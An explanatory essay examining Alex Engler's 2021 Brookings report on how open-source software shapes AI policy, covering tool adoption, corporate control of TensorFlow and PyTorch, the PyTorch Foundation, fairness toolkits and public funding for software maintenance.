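# Alex Engler on how open-source software shapes AI policy

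## The 2021 report and its argument

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may use, change and share under its licence. Most of the leading tools for building artificial intelligence are open source. In August 2021 Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, published *How open-source software shapes AI policy*, a short report for Brookings' series on AI governance. He argued that open-source software affects nearly every issue in AI policy and that policymakers mostly overlook it.

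Engler had worked for ten years as a data scientist in research organisations and government, and had taught data science at the University of Chicago and Georgetown. After Brookings he went to the White House, first as assistant director for AI policy at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and then as director for democracy and technology at the National Security Council. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Introducing the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy* reports that he became executive director of that University of Pennsylvania center in May 2025. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) still lists him in that post.

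### Code, models and access

An algorithm specifies which calculations to do and in what order. In a companion post, *Five ways that Open Source Software shapes AI policy*, Engler distinguished the algorithm from the code a developer must write before anyone can run it. If the developer publishes that code under an open-source licence, others don't have to write it themselves. Theben, Gunderson and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and limits of an open source approach to Artificial Intelligence*, list the four freedoms of open-source users: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on their changed versions. The owner of proprietary software keeps those rights.

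A deep learning framework is a library of ready-made code for building and training neural networks. The two that matter most here are Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and the result depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training means showing the network examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, using differentiation to work out which way each weight should move to reduce the error, moving it slightly, and repeating. Differentiation is tedious and much the same for every network, which is why, according to the MIT researchers Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, it was one of the first machine learning tasks to end up in standard software.

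Training produces a model, which is a file of weights that the right code can run. A company can release its framework and keep its models private, or the reverse. Someone who downloads a model can run, test and alter it on their own machines. Someone with API access sends inputs to the company's computers and gets outputs back, but never has the file. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) separates the software that builds the training data, the software that trains the model and the software that runs it, and a developer can open any one of them without the others. Weights and training data can also be released separately, and *Unbundling AI Openness* treats each as having its own consequences for security and control.

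Engler's 2021 report is about open-source code. He turned to open models in 2022, in a Brookings post opposing an EU proposal to regulate them. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both use the term "open source".

### What the policy documents left out

In 2021, comparisons of countries' strength in AI usually measured inputs: skilled people, funding, data, semiconductors, and access to computing power. Engler complained that they often left out software.

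Engler found the same gap in government documents. The US government already had a Federal Source Code Policy, which encourages agencies to release code they write or buy, but that policy and AI policy had little to do with each other. The Obama administration's AI strategy credited open source with a role in innovation but did not connect it to anything else. Trump administration documents on regulating AI, and on using it in federal agencies, mentioned open source only in passing. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), published that April, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and by his reading did not address open-source software. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise found no mention of open source in that first draft.

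Engler also quoted what he called a new European Parliament report on the missing link between Europe's open-source policies and its AI strategies. The wording matches a study by Theben and colleagues, which a Parliament committee commissioned but whose views the Parliament expressly did not adopt. From desk research, seven interviews and an online survey, they concluded that most member states dealt with open source within general digitalisation programmes. Only the Czech Republic and Finland had policy documents covering both open source and AI. Engler's phrase "largely absent" therefore seems about right, although the committee's decision to commission the study shows that some people in Brussels were already looking into the question.

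Leaving free software out of a ranking of nations is defensible, because a ranking measures differences and a tool that anyone can download gives no country an obvious edge. That reasoning is weaker for a national strategy, which has to deal with whatever AI depends on, whether or not other countries share it. It also doesn't explain why scholars of AI progress in general, who weren't ranking countries, made the same omission. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell point to a well-known list of inputs by the political scientist Allan Dafoe (computing power, talent, data, insight and money) and report that they could find no detailed study of how open-source tools shape AI development. They were summarising research that Langenkamp and Yue (2022) published in *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, eleven months after Engler's report, as an attempt at such a study.

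The omission reflects its time. By 2026, open-source AI was a subject of political dispute. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) treats it as a strategic priority for the continent, and *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American advocacy think tank, criticizes the tendency to see open development as inherently risky. Those disputes are mostly about who may have the models, while Engler was writing about the software libraries used to build them.

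### Easier tools, faster adoption

The report makes five claims. Open-source tools speed AI adoption. They help data scientists detect and reduce bias in their systems. They let researchers in other sciences use current methods and check one another's results. They help competition in many industries, but may entrench Google and Facebook, whose employees do most of the work on the two main deep learning frameworks. Finally, the tools' default settings become de facto standards, norms that hold because most people use the same tool, even though no standards body has adopted them.

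Much of the rest of the argument depends on the first claim. A bias-detection tool helps only if busy people use it, and Google gains influence from TensorFlow only if outsiders adopt it.

Engler first argues that turning an algorithm's mathematics into working code is slow and difficult, so an existing open version saves each user that effort. The open version is also likely to be better than what the user would have written. Several developers often publish rival implementations of the same algorithm, partly for the prestige, and users settle on the fastest, most versatile or best documented. Because the code is public, other people can also look for bugs. Engler describes the average data scientist as more of a data explorer and practical problem-solver than a mathematician, someone who spends the day interpreting results and fitting algorithms into a product. Many data scientists could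 not implement the more complex methods themselves.

Engler mentions scikit-learn, a free Python library, but doesn't work through an example. Suppose a data scientist at a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default, using past loans whose outcomes are known. A standard method is logistic regression. It multiplies each of a borrower's inputs (income, debt, years in the job) by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score *z*, and converts the score into a probability of default, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). To find good weights by hand, the data scientist first defines the total error as the sum over all loans of −log *p* if the borrower defaulted and −log(1 − *p*) if not. The derivative of the total error with respect to a weight is the prediction minus the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), times that weight's input, summed over all the loans. The data scientist moves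 each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its derivative's sign and repeats the process until the error stops falling.

None of this is advanced, but it is full of traps. Too large a step and the weights never settle. A very large score can overflow the computer's arithmetic. If some combination of inputs happens to split the defaulters perfectly from everyone else, the best weights are infinite and the procedure never finishes. With scikit-learn the same job looks like this, where X holds the inputs and y the outcomes:

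```
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split

X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
model.score(X_test, y_test)
```

The code sets some loans aside, fits the weights on the rest, and reports how often the model's predictions are correct for the loans set aside. Unless the user turns it off, the library also adds a penalty on large weights, which prevents the infinite-weights problem. Many users never notice this default. If the results disappoint, the data scientist can try a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Writing one by hand would be a new project, but with the library the data scientist only has to change the import and the name of the model. *70 years of machine learning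 in geoscience in review* (2020) lists support vector machines, random forests and simple neural networks among the methods in scikit-learn, along with utilities for splitting data and measuring performance.

Because the code takes only five lines, the data scientist can focus on questions that require knowledge of the bank, such as whether past borrowers resemble future ones and whether wrongly refusing a loan is worse than making a bad one. In Engler's view, these questions were always a better use of the data scientist's time.

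Engler suggested that making AI easier to use may do about as much for economic growth as training and retaining AI talent, which gets far more attention. A master's programme produces some dozens of specialists a year, while a better software library can improve the work of every working analyst who uses it. One weakness in this comparison is that writing the library takes the same scarce specialists that talent policies aim to train and retain. Tools also can't replace judgement about data, and they make bad models as easy to fit as good ones.

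Engler conceded another drawback. Easier tools are "undeniably a double-edged sword", he wrote, because they also help people who want to build cyberattacks and deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio). He gave this only one sentence, though the problem is fairly fundamental. The tools save the same skill and time whatever the user intends, and an open-source licence cannot exclude users who mean harm. According to Theben and colleagues, the criteria of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, forbid discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. A library whose licence forbade deepfakes would therefore no longer count as open source. Governments that want open-source tools widely adopted can still punish misuse, but they can't rely on the licence to prevent it.

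This doesn't undermine Engler's thesis that open-source software matters to AI policy. If anything, it gives policymakers another reason to pay attention. But it weakens any argument that governments should promote open tools because they speed adoption, since that argument requires some estimate of the harm, which Engler didn't provide.

### How good is the evidence?

The report is a policy essay of a few pages that relies on examples and other people's documents. In the section on adoption, Engler, who had done the job himself, describes a plausible mechanism but gives no figures. He includes no survey of firms, comparison of users and non-users, or estimate of time saved.

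A Berkeley group had already written in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017) that open source gives organisations the best software without licence fees or the prohibitive cost of building from scratch. In the same passage, the group credited cloud computing, which let researchers rent large amounts of processing power for a few thousand dollars. Free tools, cheap computing and striking research results all arrived within a few years of each other. Any of them could explain a rise in adoption after about 2012, so the history doesn't prove that open source caused it.

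Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interviewed 23 practitioners, all of whom called open-source tools a crucial part of their work. The interviews are useful evidence of how people build models, but they can't show what would have happened without the tools, and the sample did not include people who never took up AI.

Ten months after Engler's report, Brookings published the nearest thing to a measurement, *Engineering value* (Rock 2022). Google's release of TensorFlow in November 2015 surprised most of the industry, so Rock could treat it as a natural experiment. He used more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn to work out how much AI skill each publicly traded company already had on its staff, then compared what happened to the companies' market values. After the release, people began adding AI skills to their profiles much faster. Among companies with assets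 that complement AI, such as know-how and suitable business processes, each extra 1 percent of exposure to AI skills was associated with a gain of about $11 million in market value. However, changes in AI skills between 2014 and 2017 did not explain changes in productivity within companies over the same years. Rock thinks investors expected AI talent to become easier to hire, and so placed a higher value on the companies best placed to use it.

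Rock's findings support Engler's idea that a free tool can partly substitute for a training programme. They also suggest that tools and talent are hardly rivals, since releasing the tool seems to have produced more of the talent. But skills listed on LinkedIn don't show that companies are using AI systems, and share prices reflect what investors expect, so the study left unmeasured how much open tools speed adoption rather than just raise expectations of it. Rock also found the gains at companies that had invested in AI early, which is a narrower benefit than the broad lift to the average data scientist that Engler had in mind.

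Brookings disclosed that Microsoft supported the initiative behind the report, and that Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and the US National Science Foundation gave the institution general, unrestricted support. It stated that no donation influenced the findings. Engler criticized Google and Facebook, calling their talk of "democratizing" technology euphemistic and warning that free frameworks might entrench them further. He treated IBM and Microsoft more favorably, recommending their bias-detection tools, though those tools are well known and he also named a university's. The adoption claim is the one that suits all the corporate donors, since each gains when more businesses take up AI, and it is also the claim for which the report gives no numbers.

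## Who controls TensorFlow and PyTorch

Engler expected free AI tools to help competition in many industries, but he doubted that they would do much to curb the largest technology companies. In the Brookings report, he attributed the lead of Google, Facebook and Amazon mostly to their data and to network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people join. A new social network can download the framework that Facebook uses, but it still starts without members or data on the behavior of billions of people.

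Engler also argued that releasing TensorFlow and PyTorch may have strengthened Google and Facebook. He wrote that Google employed the overwhelming majority of TensorFlow's most prolific contributors and paid the project's administrative staff, while almost all of PyTorch's core developers worked for Facebook. Outsiders could read and use the code, but the two companies decided how it developed.

Engler says that in return for hosting the frameworks, Google and Facebook got research written in their own tools, engineers who already knew those tools, and a reputation as the places to do advanced AI work. Outside developers made the frameworks more appealing by building simpler layers on top of them, such as fast.ai for PyTorch. Frameworks without a company behind them, such as Caffe and Theano, were losing ground.

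Decent evidence supports these gains. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling shareholders that PyTorch's wide use had "been very valuable for us", because it made outside research easier for the company to use. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell found several major contributors who began as users of a project and later went to work for its sponsor.

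Engler showed why companies benefit from hosting a popular framework, but it is harder to show that these gains hurt competitors. He gave no example of a company that lost business because Google or Facebook hosted one. An engineer who learned PyTorch at university can take that skill to any employer, and a rival can use the framework without paying Meta (Facebook's name since late 2021). OpenAI, which competes with Meta in AI models, builds on PyTorch.

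### Counting commits and counting people

Engler offered no figures for his claim about control. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) later supplied some for TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers, a library from the start-up Hugging Face for downloading and adapting trained models. The data run from each project's first commit to 12 September 2022, when Meta gave up ownership of PyTorch. A commit is a saved set of code changes, tagged with its author and date.

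The researchers merged duplicate accounts, removed bots, and worked out contributors' employers from email addresses, online profiles and manual searches. To map who worked with whom, they linked any two developers who had changed the same file during the same release cycle. They also interviewed ten contributors who worked for companies other than the hosts.

In all three projects the host made roughly 80 percent of commits each year. The picture changes with other measures:

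| Host's share of | PyTorch (Meta) | TensorFlow (Google) | Transformers (Hugging Face) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits by companies | 84% | 85% | 91% |
| Net lines of code by companies | 84% | 34% | 94% |
| Developers with five or more commits | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| Developers in the network's core, 2022 | 42% | 68% | 38% |

The core here means the most densely connected group of developers on the map. By that definition, most people in PyTorch's core in 2022 worked for someone other than Meta, so "almost all" is too strong for PyTorch. Google's share of the code is much smaller than its share of commits, and Nvidia, Intel and IBM together wrote about as many lines as Google did.

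However, none of these measures shows who may accept a change. An Intel engineer can be at the center of the map and still need a Meta employee to approve the work. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) explains that only Meta's current employees could merge code into PyTorch, because Meta runs its own products on the newest version. Engler was right if "core developers" means the people who can merge code.

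The outside share also includes work that Meta paid for. The largest outside contributor to PyTorch, with about 5 percent of company commits, was Quansight, a consultancy Meta had hired for the work. One of its developers told Osborne and colleagues that an observer would think the Quansight and Meta staff were one big team.

The interviews also support Engler, although ten people is a small sample and 350 invitations drew only 13 replies. Chip makers met regularly in private with PyTorch's maintainers to exchange release plans, and an outsider couldn't follow some public proposals because they depended on undisclosed information. TensorFlow contributors described an internal Google review process and a roadmap they couldn't see.

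### Why researchers left TensorFlow

In August 2021 Engler treated TensorFlow and PyTorch as sharing a strong position. By June 2022 their shares of research use were no longer close. Langenkamp and Yue drew on the 23 interviews already described and on counts from Papers with Code, a website that matched research papers to their public code. PyTorch accounted for 62 percent of the implementations counted, TensorFlow for 7 percent and JAX, another Google framework, for 1 percent.

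The interviewees put the move to PyTorch down to small differences in how easy the tools were to use. In its original form, TensorFlow made users describe the whole calculation as a graph first and run it afterwards. PyTorch ran each line as it came. Adding two numbers shows the difference:

```
# TensorFlow 1
c = tf.constant(2) + tf.constant(3)
print(c)                      # Tensor("add:0", shape=(), dtype=int32)
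print(tf.Session().run(c))    # 5

# PyTorch
c = torch.tensor(2) + torch.tensor(3)
print(c)                      # tensor(5)
```

In the TensorFlow version, `c` is a plan for an addition, and it has no value until the user starts a session. In a real network with hundreds of steps, a researcher can't print a value halfway through to see what went wrong. The graph suited finished products, and having the whole calculation in advance allowed the software to run it faster. But researchers changed their models constantly and cared more about finding mistakes. Google eventually adopted their preferred approach, and TensorFlow 2 works much as PyTorch does.

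The counts cover only papers with public code, so they are weak evidence about companies' products, where TensorFlow may have stayed in use for longer. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also thought the counts understated the use of JAX, which Google's own DeepMind had publicly adopted. Even so, Google had the first big corporate framework and a large staff working on it, and it lost most researchers to a tool that was more pleasant to use, so hosting a popular framework is evidently not enough to keep it popular. But the researchers moved to another tech giant's framework, which is some support for Engler's view that projects without a rich sponsor would struggle.

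### The right to copy a project

Open-source licences also limit hosts' control, though Engler's report does not consider this. They let anyone copy the code and develop the copy separately, which programmers call forking. If Google made TensorFlow worse for everyone else, its users could in principle continue developing the last good version without Google.

This has happened on a small scale. One interviewee told Osborne and colleagues that Hugging Face had switched a library called text-generation-inference to a restrictive licence without consulting contributors. A handful of companies, including his own start-up, forked it and kept working together on the copy. His company also stopped contributing to Hugging Face's other projects. Facebook once tried to change the licence terms of React, its popular tool for building web pages, and failed. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give this as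 an example of how hard it is to force through an unpopular change.

Forking a deep learning framework is much harder. Every proposed change to PyTorch has to pass automatic tests on many kinds of hardware. The non-profit PyTorch Foundation now oversees the project, and in its review of 2025, the chair of its technical council said this testing cost more than $1.5 million a month (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). A fork would need similar funding and enough engineers to keep up with new chips. It would also need a new name, since Google and Meta owned their projects' trademarks when Engler wrote.

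The threat of a fork probably protects users from a sudden, obvious abuse such as a hostile licence, but it does much less to stop a host from gradually steering the project. If the host merely puts its own needs first and leaves a competitor's bug reports until last, few users will think it worth the trouble to leave.

### PyTorch after Meta

In September 2022 Zuckerberg announced that PyTorch would move to a new PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), the first governing board would have representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. The move surprised outsiders, but people at the foundation told Yue and Nagle that the two sides had discussed it privately for more than two years. So Meta was probably already considering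 it when Engler wrote that Facebook was not giving up any control.

The board has since grown, with IBM, Intel, Hugging Face and Huawei joining in 2023. Lagonsin (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon join PyTorch Foundation board*, reports that these two Chinese companies gained seats in September 2026. Under the PyTorch Foundation's charter, each top-level member appoints one representative, while ordinary members together get one for every ten members, up to three. The foundation has also taken on more software. Simpson (2026), in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, lists six projects as of December: PyTorch itself, vLLM (which runs large language models for users), DeepSpeed and Ray (which spread work over many machines), Helion (for writing low-level chip code) and Safetensors (a file format for model weights).

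Yue and Nagle measured how the transfer affected contributions. They collected the commits of 4,138 people from April 2020 to September 2023 and compared the period before the transfer with the year after it for Meta, other companies and people with no known company. They treated April to September 2022 separately because some companies already knew about the transfer by then.

Meta's participation rose during those months and then fell sharply, to about its earlier level or slightly below. Contributors from other companies went from about an 11 percent chance of making a commit in a given month to about 15 percent, though the estimate is too noisy to rule out chance. Almost all of the increase came from chip makers, whose contributors went from about 10 percent to about 20 percent, a statistically significant change. The paper reports these increases as about 26 and 47 percent, mainly because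 it divides by the later level instead of the earlier one. Cloud providers and companies that build applications did not contribute more, and the project gained very little overall.

Yue and Nagle favour an explanation that economists call a hold-up problem. A chip maker has to write code that connects its chips to PyTorch, and that work is wasted if Meta later drops support for them. Investing was therefore risky while Meta alone could make that decision. A company that only uses PyTorch has less to fear, because it can keep using the public version whatever Meta does. Chip makers did not increase their work on TensorFlow relative to other companies over the same period, so the general excitement after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably does not fully explain their increased work on PyTorch. The increase also came mainly from chip makers without a seat on the first board, which suggests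 that they were responding to the end of Meta's sole control.

The fall in Meta's own work is harder to interpret. Meta chose when to leave, and it may have given PyTorch away because it already planned to spend less on it. Yue and Nagle do not claim that the transfer caused the fall. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, but he and Yue concluded that the transfer brought hardly any net increase, which does not serve the foundation's interests.

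Engler asked whether people should be comfortable with AI that depends on "entirely corporate controlled" software. The project's board doesn't remove that worry, because large companies got every founding seat and the same few companies pay for the tests, with Meta and Amazon contributing most. Meta also kept some practical power after the transfer. As of July 2024, nearly two years later, only its employees could merge code. But Meta can no longer set the project's direction alone, and its rivals had good reason to want that change.

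Engler didn't say what such a board might do against the public interest, which determines whether the rest of the worry matters. AMD and Nvidia compete fiercely, so they are unlikely to agree on something that harms one of them. Board members could more easily agree to neglect something none of them sells, such as support for old or cheap hardware that a poor university relies on. That risk is a fair reason to want other people on the board, though there is no evidence yet that such neglect has happened.

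### Standards without a standards body

Engler's argument about standards follows from his argument about control. Bodies such as ISO, IEEE and Europe's CEN-CENELEC convene experts to agree on written rules, partly so that different companies' products work together. In machine learning, he argued, the default settings of open-source tools had already become de facto standards. When a library's developers choose a default, most users keep it, tutorials repeat it, and other tools come to depend on it.

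Engler gave several reasons why formal standards bodies would find it hard to catch up. Programmers had already found ways to make different systems work together, such as containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run on another machine. Data scientists picked up their habits from Twitter, blog posts and documentation, and few open-source developers seemed to take part in standards meetings. In deep learning, Google and Facebook might not want to give up their influence to a committee. But he noted that Google, IBM and Microsoft took part in the standards bodies, which suggests they expected the results to matter.

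This argument is persuasive for technical interfaces but much less so for rules about conduct. PyTorch can determine how a programmer writes a neural network. It has no default for how a bank should document a lending model or who should answer complaints about it, and a standards body can still write those rules.

Chip support is a good test because it is a question of interfaces and a lot of money depends on it. The Stack's *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation* quotes Mark Collier, the foundation's executive director, as saying that nobody wants to release a new AI chip that PyTorch and vLLM don't support. One of the foundation's working groups now writes design guidance and tools for companies that want to connect new chips. Engler associated this sort of work with standards bodies and expected it to happen inside open-source projects, as it does here. He did not foresee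 that the companies would do it together.

Like PyTorch, the Model Context Protocol was designed by one company, adopted by others, and put under shared governance only after it was in wide use. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as an open specification for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, so that a developer could write one connector for a database instead of a different one for each model. OpenAI, a direct competitor, adopted it in March 2025, and Google soon followed. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

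## Paying for open tools and consulting their developers

No government made Meta give up PyTorch or Anthropic give up the Model Context Protocol. Engler did want governments to act on open-source AI, but his recommendations lie scattered through the Brookings report and its companion post. There are five:

- Government agencies and private foundations should fund open-source tools for ethical AI and help more people adopt them.
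- Grant-makers should pay for maintenance (the continuing work of fixing, documenting and updating software) as well as for research.
- Governments should encourage publicly funded AI research projects to release their code.
- Any debate about competition in the technology sector should take account of Google's and Facebook's dominance in deep learning frameworks.
- Policymakers and standards bodies should bring in open-source developers.

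Engler gave no budget, named no responsible agency and offered no way to choose which projects to fund. He didn't say what a competition authority should do about the two frameworks once it had taken them into account. He also didn't propose licensing or restricting the tools, though he conceded that people can misuse them.

### What a fairness toolkit computes

Engler's main candidates for funding were free toolkits that help data scientists find and reduce bias in their models. He named IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and the University of Chicago's Aequitas. Their basic function is to compare how a model treats different groups of people.

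Suppose an employer's model shortlists job applicants from two groups, and everyone it shortlists is in fact qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 80 | 24 |
| Shortlisted | 60 | 18 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 30% | 18% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 75% | 75% |

With Fairlearn, a data scientist can get the last two rows from a few lines of code:

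```
from fairlearn.metrics import MetricFrame, selection_rate
from sklearn.metrics import recall_score

MetricFrame(
    metrics={"of all": selection_rate, "of qualified": recall_score},
    y_true=qualified, y_pred=shortlisted, sensitive_features=group,
).by_group
```

By the first measure, the model favours group A by 12 percentage points, and by the second it treats the groups identically. The employer can't simply satisfy both. To shortlist 30 percent of group B, the model would have to pick 30 people, but only 24 are qualified. Whether the second measure is the right one depends on where the "qualified" label came from. If managers who had underrated group B for years assigned the label, equal treatment of the "qualified" passes their bias on. The employer can't use the software to find out whether that happened.

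The toolkits also include methods meant to reduce a gap. One method in AI Fairness 360, called reweighing, changes how much each person counts in training. Suppose the employer trains its next model on these 300 people, 104 of whom are qualified. If qualification were unrelated to group, group B would have about 34.7 qualified members instead of 24, so each of the 24 gets a weight of 34.7 / 24, or about 1.44. Each qualified member of group A gets about 0.87, and the unqualified get weights by the same rule. In the weighted data, group and qualification are unrelated, so there is no link between them for the model to learn.

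### Tools for people without time

Engler argued for funding these tools because many data scientists already know and care about AI bias, but their employers press them to finish products rather than examine them for discrimination. A ready-made tool makes it easier to do the right thing. He also wrote that more government oversight of AI was "certainly necessary", and presented funding as an additional measure.

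Ten months later, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, reported on eleven practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. The practitioners first built a model to decide which Portuguese secondary school pupils needed extra tutoring. They then thought aloud while they explored AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn and tried to apply one of them.

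Nine of the eleven participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such features. This often fails because other columns can stand in for the missing one, which none of the seven considered. Five people changed the type of prediction they were making because the toolkits supported another type better. Most copied the example code from the documentation, and only one tried to work out what a choice of metric would mean for the pupils.

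Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, which supports Engler's account of the pressures. Of the 24 people who answered one question, 14 said they would look for the fastest available fix. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, and 22 of 24 said stakeholder demand mattered in deciding whether to test for fairness.

That last answer suggests that Engler's two levers depend on each other. A free toolkit makes a fairness test cheaper, but somebody still has to want the test, and a regulator can create that demand. The evidence is limited because the practitioners had about an hour with unfamiliar software, and the survey sample was small and self-selected. Neither part of the study followed a company long enough to see whether a toolkit made its products less discriminatory.

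The practitioners did like some things. Eight of them noticed that Fairlearn works much like scikit-learn, which they already used, and several praised a Fairlearn dashboard that turned the results into charts they could show to managers. Fairlearn's team has since stopped developing the dashboard. Maintaining it would have been the kind of expense that Engler thought research grants didn't cover.

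Fairlearn, which Microsoft started, is still maintained and is now run by a community. piwheels' *fairlearn* page, which tracks releases of the Python package, dates version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026. According to Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* change list, much of the work went into supporting newer versions of Python and of SciPy, a scientific library. Such maintenance earns little recognition in research, but without it a data scientist with an up-to-date computer would eventually be unable to install the toolkit.

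### Releasing research code

Engler begins his argument about science with a 2007 paper in which a group of machine learning researchers called the lack of openly available implementations a major obstacle to progress. By 2021 he thought that problem had mostly gone away. Biologists could use Bioconductor, a collection of more than two thousand open tools for analysing genomes, and other scientists were using Keras, a simpler interface to TensorFlow, to identify parts of mRNA molecules.

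Shared code also makes results easier to check. Small differences in how programmers implement an algorithm can change the answer. For example, the standard logistic regression function in R, another programming language, lacks scikit-learn's default penalty on large weights, so two teams could each report fitting a logistic regression to the same data and get different weights. Using the same library with the same settings avoids this problem. A mistake in the library could still give both teams wrong results, though Engler expected widely used code to get more scrutiny.

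When Engler wrote, about 50 percent of papers at NeurIPS and 70 percent at ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, came with the code for their experiments. The share that used open-source software was surely much higher, since nearly everyone training a neural network relied on TensorFlow, PyTorch or something similar. Readers could therefore be unable to repeat a paper's experiments even if it used only open libraries.

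The companion post for Brookings suggested encouraging federally funded AI projects to publish their code. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) similarly proposed counting the release of software under an open-source licence towards a research project's duty to spread its results.

Requiring researchers to release their code costs the funder little, but code alone often isn't enough to reproduce their work. Osborne (2025), in *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI*, summarises a forum in Paris where participants said they had trouble reproducing AI models because developers disclosed too little about their data and training. Researchers also struggled to get enough computing power. Such a rule would therefore help most with experiments small enough for another laboratory to rerun.

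### Who pays for upkeep

In 2021 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research in computing, was spending tens of millions of dollars jointly with Amazon on academic research into AI fairness. Engler expected the research to produce valuable software, but he expected even the best of it to struggle for money once the grants ended, because public funding for code mostly stopped at early-stage research. The same programme partly funded the toolkit study by Deng and colleagues, which helped show developers where their tools were failing people.

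Governments soon became more willing to pay for maintenance, but apparently for a different reason. In late 2021 programmers discovered a severe security flaw in Log4j, a free library that a huge number of Java programs use to record their activity. Osborne (2024), in *Public-private funding models in open source software development*, calls the discovery a turning point in government interest in funding open source.

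The NSF began a programme for open-source "ecosystems" in 2022. Its first awards gave nearly $8 million to more than 20 projects, according to the EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *NSF invests nearly $8 million in inaugural cohort of open-source projects*. A successor with more emphasis on security, *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)*, is now open and offers $40 million in all, with deadlines in September 2026 and March 2027. About 30 teams can get up to $300,000 each for planning. Another ten or so can get up to $1.5 million each to build an organisation that will run their project, and a further ten can get the same amount to make an existing project safer.

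This NSF funding is closer to what Engler wanted, since applicants must already have a public open-source product. However, much of the money goes into creating organisations that will have to sustain themselves. The NSF's listed measures of success include new datasets, start-ups, new technologies and people hired. A team that spent its grant fixing bugs and answering users' questions would have little to report on those measures.

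Germany pays for maintenance more directly. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, which started in October 2022 and now belongs to the government-owned Sovereign Tech Agency, commissions specific work on software that other software depends on. Shiah reported in *Celebrating two years of empowering public digital infrastructure* that the fund had invested over €23 million in 60 technologies and received nearly 500 proposals worth more than €114 million. On 2 December 2026, the FreeBSD Foundation announced another €464,160 from the agency for FreeBSD, a free operating system (Dickison, 2026, *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*).

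The fund's growth may be ending. *Kein Moos für Open Source* (Menhard 2026) reports that the draft federal budget for 2027 would give the agency €27.4 million, and that the budget line containing this money is about €370,000 smaller than the year before. For comparison, Germany's federal administration spent €481.4 million on Microsoft licences in 2025.

Neither the American nor the German scheme is specifically for AI or fairness tools. Scikit-learn is the best-documented case of an AI library receiving public money. Osborne interviewed 25 of its maintainers and funders between November 2021 and April 2023. Inria, a French public research institute, had put an estimated €1.5 million into it over 13 years, or roughly €115,000 a year. Companies could join a consortium for €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 a year, and some, including Nvidia, also paid for individual developers.

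In November 2021, the French government announced €32 million to expand scikit-learn and develop other open data science tools. Seventeen months later, at the time of the last interview, the money had not arrived. One official explained that the government wanted a measurable return, which is hard to promise for a free product. Scikit-learn could wait because it had other income, but a project with two unpaid maintainers and no sponsor might not have survived the delay.

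One corporate sponsor asked for changes to the documentation that two maintainers regarded as free advertising, and the maintainers refused. To protect themselves, they had already arranged that the committee on which sponsors sit cannot override the maintainers when two-thirds of them agree. Some of the largest users, including Google and Meta, had sent useful bug reports and code but had not directly funded the project. The community manager said such contributions made more work for the maintainers, who have to review them.

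### Choosing what to fund

A funder with €27 million can't support every project, and who gets the money depends largely on how it measures them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, ranked organisations by the AI software they publish on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Microsoft came first on stars, which are users' bookmarks, and on commits. CSET also counted dependencies, meaning how often other public projects build on an organisation's code. Explosion, a German company that makes the text-processing library spaCy, came first on that measure, with ten times as many as Microsoft.

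A funder who chose projects by their stars would send public money to one of the richest companies in the world. Dependencies are a better guide to what would break if a project collapsed, although CSET could count only public code and may have missed much private use of Microsoft's tools. But a dependency count doesn't show which projects are short of people. One scikit-learn maintainer gave the example of OpenBLAS, a library of fast matrix arithmetic beneath much scientific software, which had just two maintainers. Many users depend on it through other libraries without knowing it exists, so a funder has to trace the whole chain of dependencies and find out who is doing the work.

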